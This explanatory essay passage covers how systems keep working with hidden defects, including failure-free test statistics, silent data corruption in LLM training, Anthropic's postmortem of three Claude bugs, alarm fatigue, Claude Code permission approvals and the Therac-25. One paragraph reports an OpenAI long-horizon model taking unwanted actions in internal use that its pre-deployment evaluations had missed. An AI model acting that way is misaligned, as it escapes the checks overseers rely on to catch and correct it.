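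Since nobody knows *p*, a cautious assessor can choose the value that makes the forecast worst. That value is neither large nor tiny, because a large *p* would probably have caused a failure already and a tiny one is unlikely to cause one soon. With *q* at 50% before testing, a system with a clean record has at least an 83% chance of surviving another run of the same length, whatever *p* is. With *q* at 90%, the chance is at least 97%. Both are much higher than the 50% chance that Littlewood and Strigini calculated for an observer with no such confidence.

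This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Assessors can rarely justify a probability for every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend one or two statements, such as a value for *q*. The method uses whichever set of prior beliefs consistent with those statements gives the claim the least support.

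Prior beliefs can matter a lot, as the contrast agent example shows. Winkler and colleagues assumed that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% bound fell to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. They also found that several priors meant to express ignorance gave very different answers, because the data contained no reactions to outweigh them.

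They argue that using a pessimistic bound isn't always cautious either, because it can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-alarm rate gives a probability below 2% that she had the disorder. Using the average rate implied by expert opinion and the clean record gives about 5%.

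The weak point in the argument from fault-freeness is the value of *q*. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the inspections and analyses required by aviation standards are evidence for a high *q*, and they proposed asking certifiers for estimates and counting how many approved systems had ever failed. A developer's track record is limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all ten of its previous products, an observer with no other information should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that hardly anyone collects evidence on how well such methods work, including how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false.

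### What the count takes for granted

Dividing three by the number of trials gives a meaningful result only if the trials are independent, the conditions and the system stay the same, and somebody notices every failure.

If the greenhouse program checks the temperature every minute, it completes about 10,000 checks in a week. In a mild week, very few of these checks, and perhaps none, test whether the heater can cope with frost. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a similar example from driving, in which a sudden change in conditions could cause an autonomous vehicle to make several mistakes in a row.

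The operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions a system encounters in use, can also change. The software that Ariane 5 reused from Ariane 4 failed because of such a change. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Running more copies over the same period wouldn't have revealed the fault, because they would all have run through the same dates. Four years without a leap day aren't a representative sample, but someone would have to think of leap days to notice the gap.

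A program's stored state can make its past a poor guide to its future, even when nothing outside the program changes. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that works every time until its counter passes 65,535 and wraps round to zero, and then it fails. A million copies that each run for an hour would accumulate a million hours without any of their counters wrapping.

When a system is changed, part of its record may no longer apply. A repair may remove one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show that the change affects only an isolated part. Otherwise, Daniels and Tudor say, they have to restart the count of failure-free operation.

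The rule of three also holds only if people notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d* of failures, the probability of seeing a failure in one trial is *pd*, and the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*nd*). When half of all failures go unnoticed, 10,000 apparently clean trials give the same bound as 5,000 fully checked clean ones. If nobody would notice any failure, a clean record gives no evidence about the failure rate. One way to estimate *d* is to check a sample of the cases that raised no alarm.

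The same problem affects automated tests. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. As the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used conservative Bayesian inference to study how an assessor's doubt about whether tests are independent affects an assessment. They took their target, a system that fails on no more than one in 10,000 demands, from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. If tests are independent, a conventional analysis needs between 10,000 and 100,000 failure-free tests to show with 99% confidence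 that a system meets this target.

The beliefs in the analysis are illustrative and don't come from the plant. Salako and Zhao imagined three assessors who each expect an average of one failure in 10,000 demands but start with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets the target. All three see a 5% chance that each test outcome tends to resemble the previous one and a 5% chance that it tends to differ from it.

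Salako and Zhao modelled this with one extra quantity, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If this equals the ordinary failure probability, the tests are independent. If it equals one, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure probability of one in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests, so successes after the first would add no evidence. This could happen if the tests were all much easier than real demands, or if the program marking the answers accepted wrong ones.

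For the assessor who starts at 63%, their formula gives approximately these results.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Conservative confidence with the doubts included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Confidence that the system meets the target peaks after about 22,000 demands and then falls towards zero, even if the system never fails. A system that meets the target but still has some faults should eventually fail if the tests are independent. For example, one that fails on average once in 20,000 demands has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. A longer run without failure therefore makes it more likely that the tests can't reveal failures, and the conservative method assumes that if they can't, the system misses the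 target.

Confidence falls only because of the 5% chance that outcomes resemble each other. Without that chance, confidence rises to certainty. The chance that outcomes tend to alternate makes almost no difference.

This analysis is deliberately harsh, because it puts the whole 5% doubt on the worst case, in which the tests are perfectly correlated and the system is too unreliable. It also gives no weight to the possibility that the system is free of faults. If an assessor gave that possibility a 50% probability and kept the same 5% doubt, confidence would eventually settle at about 91%, because fault-free software also passes every test. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results consistent with this.

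Someone who suspects the tests are too easy can't remove the suspicion by running more of them. They could use harder cases, have a second program mark the answers, or put known faults into a copy of the system and see whether the tests find them. In their follow-up, Salako and Zhao found that a record with some failures can sometimes justify more confidence than a perfect one. A few scattered failures show that the tests can detect failures and that failures don't always come in clusters. Each failure still adds considerably to the testing needed to support the original claim.

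### Extending trust in steps

A clean record can rule out frequent failures that somebody would have noticed, in the version and conditions it covers. That is enough for many purposes. A few thousand realistic tests without a failure can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, and engineers can sometimes design a system so that no single part needs a stronger claim.

At Sizewell B, the software-based protection system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a separate hardwired system had a target of one in 10,000. If they fail independently at those rates, both will fail on the same demand once in ten million demands. Engineers can test each system against its own target, but they still need a good argument that the two won't fail for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance from 1991, which said assessors should never assume that safety-critical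 software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. In their retrospective, they rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, since a few lines of code are easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

Airliners can't always be divided up in this way, and testing covers only a tiny fraction of their use. Rushby and colleagues note that flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. They suggest that certifiers initially need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the whole service life. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

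Starting from 1,000 flights, the record would have to double about 16 times to reach 62 million. If the software has a 90% chance of being fault-free, the risk of a failure is at most 10% over the whole service life and, provided that the earlier flights were representative and free of failures, at most 2.6% during any one doubling. Early passengers take a risk that helps protect later ones, but only if someone stops expanding the fleet when a failure occurs.

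## How can a system with a serious defect keep working?

The simplest reason is that nothing has triggered the defect yet. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a processor in a Facebook data centre with one faulty core, one of the units that run programs. When a program raised 1.1 to the power 52 and dropped the decimals, the core correctly gave 142, but for the power 53 it gave 0 instead of 156. It also got the power 68 wrong and the power 78 right. A program that never needed one of the bad powers could have run on this core for years. Similarly, the unprotected conversion that destroyed Ariane 5 had been harmless on Ariane 4 because nothing triggered it there.

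A system can also keep running with an active defect because a backup does the defective part's work, the monitor checks the wrong thing, or the incorrect output looks normal.

### Backups that hide a loss

Suppose a greenhouse has two heaters, either of which can keep it warm alone, and each has a 1% chance of breaking down in any month, independently of the other. If the grower tests both at the end of every month and repairs whatever has broken, the heating fails only when both break in the same month. The chance of that happening within ten years is about 1%. If she never tests them and waits for the greenhouse to get cold, the chance that the heating fails is 49%. The greenhouse is just as warm with one heater as with two, so she can't tell from the temperature that she has lost her backup.

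Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, warn of the same effect in large cloud services. If software works around bad components without detecting them, nobody replaces them, and eventually there are more than the system can tolerate. In one incident they describe, at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, a server was running short of capacity, but a bug in resource reporting hid this from the storage manager, which decided which servers should hold new data. The manager kept sending the server data until it crashed and rebooted. After rebooting, the server looked healthy but was still short of capacity, so the manager sent it more data and it crashed again.

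After a while, a failure detector marked the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. This was a reasonable response to one bad server, but together with a flaw in how the system copied data, the removal reduced total available storage and put more pressure on the remaining servers. More of them began to crash and reboot, and the detector removed those too, until the losses cascaded into a major failure.

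Adding spare parts can even make a service worse if the system recognises only some kinds of failure. When a central switch in a data centre's network stops, the routing software sends traffic through the others. When a switch merely drops some of the messages, the software usually keeps using it. If a network has *n* central switches and a request sends messages to *m* servers, each through a randomly chosen switch, the chance that the request passes through a particular switch is

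1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵐ

If a request goes to 100 servers, each through one of 16 switches chosen at random, it has a 99.8% chance of using any given switch. If the request has to wait for nearly all the servers to reply, one bad switch can delay almost every request, and each extra switch is another that could go bad.

### Gray failure

Huang and colleagues use the term *gray failure* for cases where at least one user of a system observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own monitor shows it as healthy. The user may be a person or another program.

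In one type of incident at Azure, customers' virtual machines (rented simulated computers) lost their network connections, for example because of a driver bug. The monitor relied on heartbeats, regular signals that show a machine is running. The heartbeats travelled over a local link to the physical host, which forwarded them, so they kept arriving after the customer's connection had broken. Azure did not start repairs until the customer complained. The monitor missed the failure, but the failure was not silent, because the customer could tell something was wrong.

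A memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up memory it should have released, shows how a gray failure can develop. At first the system keeps working despite the leak, then it becomes slow enough for users to notice, and finally it crashes. The monitor may raise an alarm only at the crash, when the alarm is accurate but too late to be useful.

Huang and colleagues say that gray failure causes most cloud incidents, but they base this on their experience at Azure and give no counts. Their definition is also broad, since a customer who has misconfigured their own program may see the system as unhealthy too. The definition still explains why a monitor can work as designed and miss what matters to users.

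The obvious remedy is to measure something closer to what users experience. A cloud company can't track how every customer uses its machines, but it can send test messages between servers and time them, as long as the extra traffic doesn't slow down a network that already has problems. The same gap exists in the clusters that train AI models. *GUARD*, which describes a monitoring system for these clusters, notes that the usual health checks focus on whether machines work correctly and often miss machines that have become slow.

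### Wrong results that look normal

Silent data corruption happens when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The monitor then receives no sign of the problem, and users may not see one either.

Facebook's faulty core affected a program that decompressed stored files. The program first calculated each file's size so that it could skip empty files. The core sometimes returned a size of zero for files that had contents, so the program skipped those too, and they were missing from the output. No step looked like an error, and engineers learned of the problem only when other software couldn't find the files and reported that data had been lost.

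Dixit and colleagues found nothing wrong in the machine's logs. The errors seemed random at first because the program spread its work across several cores. When the engineers ran the program on the faulty core alone, the same inputs failed every time. They had to start from 430,000 lines of machine-level code to find the instruction responsible.

Facebook's tests on hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of defective processors. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines at Google. Both rates are very roughly one in a thousand and include only detected defects. Earlier research had concentrated on random errors caused by radiation, which don't keep recurring on the same chip. The errors at Facebook were repeatable and far more common than that research had predicted. According to *Cores that don't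 count*, the defects at Google had escaped the manufacturers' tests, and a small change to a program could greatly change how reliably it ran on a defective core.

### Silent corruption in AI training

Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting text. At each step, thousands of chips called GPUs calculate changes to the weights and combine their results, so one chip's mistake can reach the whole model. Engineers mainly watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts.

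*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. It also cites Google's estimate that a corruption event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for corruption more systematically at ByteDance. Training software already repeats some calculations to save memory, and their monitor, AEGIS, checks that the original and repeated results match bit for bit. It also samples large matrix multiplications and calculates a total for each in two ways. If the totals differ by too much, AEGIS repeats the multiplication when the GPU is idle. The checks slowed training by 0.86%.

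In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, equivalent to one incident every eight days in a 10,000-GPU job. The rate fell as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. Meta's figure counts only corruption that interrupted the job, so if the same proportion applied there, the figure would leave out most of the corruption.

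The GPU manufacturer's own diagnostic tests took hours and caught only two of eight faulty machines. Another study at ByteDance had put the tests' detection rate at about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier screening. All eight machines had passed strict tests before joining the cluster, which had already removed the faults that tests catch easily. AEGIS also missed one more faulty GPU, which other checks found, because the GPU's errors occurred in a part of the calculation that AEGIS didn't cover.

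A faulty GPU can also appear to recover. The diagnostic tool had flagged one GPU for a memory fault, but after a reboot it passed every offline test. A month later it was corrupting data again, and the tool reported the same fault.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the defects showed up in tests before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months, a tenth within six months and 40% after about a year. A GPU that passes its tests and runs well for months may therefore still develop a defect. The defective GPUs' error counters, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

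Hardware faults are rare, so engineers who see a strange result tend to suspect their own software, often for days or weeks. Zheng and colleagues describe a team that started ten training runs from the same saved copy of a model. The loss jumped in the first two runs, but the next two were normal. It jumped again in four of the remaining six, at different steps than in the first two. A software bug would usually appear at the same step each time, so the team began to suspect the hardware. The cause turned out to be a faulty GPU. Measuring more closely can make such a fault harder to find. When researchers added detailed checks to the calculations on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the checks changed the timing.

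### How much harm do the errors do?

A wrong number in a training run is an error, but it leads to a failure only if the finished model is worse. Ma and colleagues paired 15 defective machines with healthy ones. Both machines in a pair trained the same model with every operation in the same order, so any difference between their results came from the hardware. Three of the defective machines made no errors in the first experiment, while the worst got about 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. In a single training step, the errors changed the overall direction and size of the adjustment to the model by at most about 5%.

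Over a longer period, the loss on the defective machines stayed close to that on the healthy ones, but the models' weights drifted apart. This isn't necessarily harmful, since many different sets of weights can work equally well. Models fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task, on most of the defective machines also performed about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones. On some machines, however, the loss suddenly jumped, and in some cases this ruined the model. All 15 defective machines had already failed a test, so they may not be typical of those that pass.

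The loss is a poor detector of defects because training tolerates a lot of noise. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a calculation by up to 10%. The loss initially differed by less than 5% from that of an undisturbed run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

More sensitive detectors also catch large disturbances more often than small ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that raised only one false alarm in 1,628 clean training steps. In tests on two small models, it caught 41% to 43% of the events in which researchers corrupted 10 values, and 78% to 86% of those in which they corrupted 100,000. The smaller events can still do harm, because a single wrong value can be enormous. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs, for example, sometimes returned infinity. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026),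 Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao found that some faults they introduced caused brief jumps in the loss and others changed the weights permanently. They limited the damage by repeating the latest training step whenever their detector raised an alarm. This worked in models of up to 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Silent corruption occurs in more than one manufacturer's chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), an account of Meta's move to training on AMD as well as Nvidia GPUs, lists it among the new problems that engineers had to solve when they used the AMD chips at large scale.

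### Three bugs in Claude

An AI service can keep answering while its answers get worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how this happened to the model Claude in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This share is much larger than the overall share of requests because each user sends many messages. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server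 as the first.

A configuration mistake on 25 August caused the second bug, which made Claude occasionally produce words or characters that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this bug or the third one affected.

A workaround for another problem had accidentally hidden the third bug. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing a token (a word or part of a word) from a list of likely candidates. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But a fast method of finding the most likely tokens had a separate bug, which made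 it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Until the engineers removed the workaround, nobody knew that it had also been hiding this bug. This was an example of the unintentional redundancy that Avižienis and colleagues describe.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried each change on a small group before releasing it. These checks missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. If an evaluation of 1,000 questions had passed through the faulty routing when it affected 0.8% of requests, about eight questions would have gone to the wrong servers. If that had turned four right answers wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points. When a model gets about 80% of such questions right, its score varies by about 1.3 points by chance, so nobody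 would have noticed the drop.

A 16% error rate should have been easier to detect, but only with tests run on the live service at the right time. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

Anthropic learned of the problem from users' complaints. In early August it couldn't distinguish these from the usual variation in feedback, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for it to investigate. The investigation was slow because the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. It began releasing a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Anthropic's *Model output quality*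 (2025), the incident's entry on its public status page, reported on 12 September that the company had acted on all the causes it had found.

### Failures that the tests didn't contain

A defect can also go undetected because the tests are shorter or simpler than real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it took kinds of unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

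The model did perform well in the earlier evaluations, but a longer task gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The account comes from the company itself and doesn't include how often the failures occurred, so it shows that the model had a problem despite passing the tests, but not how unreliable the model was.

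### Which defects are dangerous?

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short essay from 1998, Richard Cook, an American anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued that complex systems always contain a changing mixture of latent defects. They keep running because they have many layers of protection, including the people who operate them. Removing every defect would cost too much, and it's hard to tell in advance which ones will matter. A disaster usually requires several small failures to combine.

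Cook's claim is difficult to refute, because a system with no known defects may still have some. A very simple program may well have no faults, but Cook was writing about hospitals, power plants and other complex systems, for which the claim is at least plausible. Facebook had hundreds of defective processors in a fleet that served billions of people, and Anthropic had three serious bugs at once in a service that kept running.

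It is less clear that disasters need several defects, because the number of causes depends partly on how finely an investigator divides them. The loss of Ariane 5 could be blamed on one programming fault or on several decisions that came before it. Facebook's missing files could be blamed on one bad core, or on both the core and a program that skipped files when it got a size of zero.

If Cook is right, finding a defect after an accident explains little by itself, since an inspector could have found defects the week before. To tell whether a defect is dangerous, we need to know how often its trigger occurs and what could make it happen more often. Anthropic's routing error had existed for more than three weeks before an ordinary change in traffic made it up to 20 times as common. We also need to know what else would have to go wrong before harm occurs. A broken heater is a minor problem while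 the other one works and the grower knows she is relying on it.

It also matters how long the defect would go unnoticed and whether people could undo the damage. During training, engineers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can return to one from before the corruption began. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much a defective GPU would cost, depending on how often its errors visibly affect the loss.

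| Share of steps with a visible error | Steps before the first one, on average | Spoiled checkpoints | Computing needed to find the GPU by rerunning the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | at most 1 | 0.03% of a full training run |
| 1% | 100 | about 1 | 2.9% of a full training run |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 or more | 2.9 full training runs |

A GPU that makes errors constantly is often less of a problem than one that makes them occasionally, because engineers find constant errors almost immediately. The worst error rate is low enough to escape testing but high enough to cause damage during use.

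Defects can also get worse. Zheng and colleagues found that once a GPU starts making silent errors, its error rate usually rises, and Huang and colleagues describe a similar progression in cloud systems. Both groups studied defects that had already attracted attention, so they probably saw few that stayed small. Still, a second measurement a month later is often more useful than the first alone, because it shows whether the repair can wait until a convenient time.

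The safety margin can be harder to establish than this. Anthropic's engineers had a sensible reason for removing the December workaround, but they didn't know it was a safeguard, so counting the known safeguards wouldn't have helped them. Directly comparing the fast method of choosing tokens with a slower, exact one might have exposed the hidden bug while the workaround was still in place.

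## How do people respond to frequent alarms and long quiet periods?

An alarm prevents harm only if somebody responds to it, and the response depends partly on how the monitor has behaved in the past. A grower may take longer to get out of bed if her buzzer has woken her for nothing all winter. If it has been quiet all winter, she may stop looking at the thermometer. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish *compliance*, the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, from *reliance*, the tendency to take no action as long as no alert comes.

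In principle, whether people act on an alarm (compliance) should depend only on how likely the alarm is to be correct, and whether they trust the monitor's silence (reliance) should depend only on how likely it is that all is well when the monitor is silent. If a grower's frost buzzer often sounds for nothing but has never missed a cold night, the grower should doubt its alarms but still sleep soundly when it is quiet.

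### False alarms, misses and attention

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Their 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge went out of range, which happened in half the trials. One group worked unaided. The other groups heard a synthesised voice announce these failures, and knew in advance whether it made mistakes and of what kind. Over 80 trials, one version of the alarm was always right, one gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and one missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms.

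| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were safe | Average response to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same failures, no alarm) |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| Gave false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds |
| Missed failures | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds |

False alarms made the students about four times slower to respond to a true alarm, and slower even than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed failures still responded quickly when it sounded, and by watching the gauge themselves they caught 95% of the failures it missed.

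The false alarms also reduced reliance on the aid, even though its silence always meant that nothing had failed. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, the average tracking error was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the group with misses, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. The students with false alarms were apparently still checking the gauge when they had no reason to. Dixon and his colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may come to distrust the whole device. Alternatively, the constant interruptions may have disrupted the tracking. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier used eye tracking in an experiment with simulated drone flights. Their paper, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also found that frequent false alarms drew attention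 to the gauges and away from other tasks.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only about eight students. The conditions were also extreme, since the worst aid sounded in 80% of the trials without a failure. A later study of professionals at work found no comparable harm. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but there was no evidence that their controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they were evidently following the traffic themselves. People who can easily check alarms against other information may have less reason to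 ignore them altogether.

When a system performs steadily, as in a long quiet period, people seem to check it less. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance as a recognised reason why operators fail to react. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured this in 1993, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. Participants caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low.

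### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital alarms sound far more often than most people could investigate. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. Even if only a fifth needed a response, each patient would need one about every nine minutes.

Under an international standard for medical equipment, an alarm is *actionable* if it calls for an intervention within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. An alarm can be true but not actionable, as when a patient's heart rate crosses the limit and recovers before a nurse reaches the bed. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, while *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites research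 that classed 85% to 99% as false or clinically insignificant. Both figures therefore group true but unimportant alarms with the false alarms expected when emergencies are rare.

*Alarm fatigue* is a loss of sensitivity to alarms that leads staff to respond late, inadequately or not at all. In a survey of 92 staff in São Paulo, *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* found that 85% of nurses and 69% of nursing technicians thought frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. About 18% of the staff had experienced an alarm-related adverse event. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another described a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her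 back turned. Somebody had silenced the alarm, so the staff noticed too late to prevent a poor recovery.

Much of this evidence is self-reported by staff, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. A difference would be expected if fatigue built up steadily with exposure, but the study surveyed only 70 nurses, and even those who work a few shifts a month hear thousands of alarms. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis of Chinese studies, reports a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. The alarms may contribute to the burnout, but exhausted nurses may also find alarms harder to cope with.

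Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which alarm fatigue and false alarms both fell after nurses learned to manage alarms and set limits for each patient. It also cites evidence that nurses often keep the default settings, so changing the defaults may achieve more than asking nurses to adjust every monitor. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a heart unit in Boston that changed its defaults. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the unit reported no adverse events from missed cardiac problems. The study compared one unit before and after the change, so it couldn't rule out a small increase in rare missed emergencies.

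### Permission requests from AI coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents face a similar stream of interruptions. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code pauses for permission before running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

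A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because approving 97% of requests is right if those requests are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

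The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, since it published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Still, the decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with people learning from harmless requests to approve without reading.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users avoid the interruptions but also lose the safeguard.

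### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) is the standard account.

The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fired the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a lethal dose.

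When the software detected a problem, it often displayed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual didn't explain these codes. For many malfunctions, the machine just paused, and the operator could continue by pressing the P key. One operator later testified that stoppages were common and usually had nothing to do with patient safety. She had been taught in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported that the machine produced about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

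At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed the mistake, corrected it and started the treatment. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose. She was used to such pauses, so she pressed P to continue. The room's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken, so she didn't know that the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up. The beam hit him again, and he died five months later.

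Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, and because the operator finished her correction within that time, one part of the program missed it. The machine then used the X-ray beam settings with the turntable in the electron position. The radiation was so intense that it saturated the dose sensors, which gave a low reading. Malfunction 54 was a true alarm, but the low reading on the display made it look like one of the many harmless ones.

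AECL's engineers tested the machine, couldn't reproduce the malfunction and told the centre that an overdose was impossible. The centre resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again, and another patient received a fatal overdose. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked out that the speed of editing triggered the malfunction, and they learned to produce the message at will.

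AECL had made the opposite mistake with the machine's record. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing and use had reduced them, and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. A company manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if those hours had been free of failures and representative of later use, the rule of three would have supported only a claim of less than one failure per 900 hours.

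Some of the Therac-25's software came from an older machine, the Therac-20, whose good record appeared to show that the software was safe. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that the Therac-20 had the same editing fault. When students there entered unusual settings, the machine sometimes blew its fuses because separate hardware prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. AECL had left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. The Therac-20's good record had depended on both its software and its hardware, and nobody had recorded the blown fuses as software failures.

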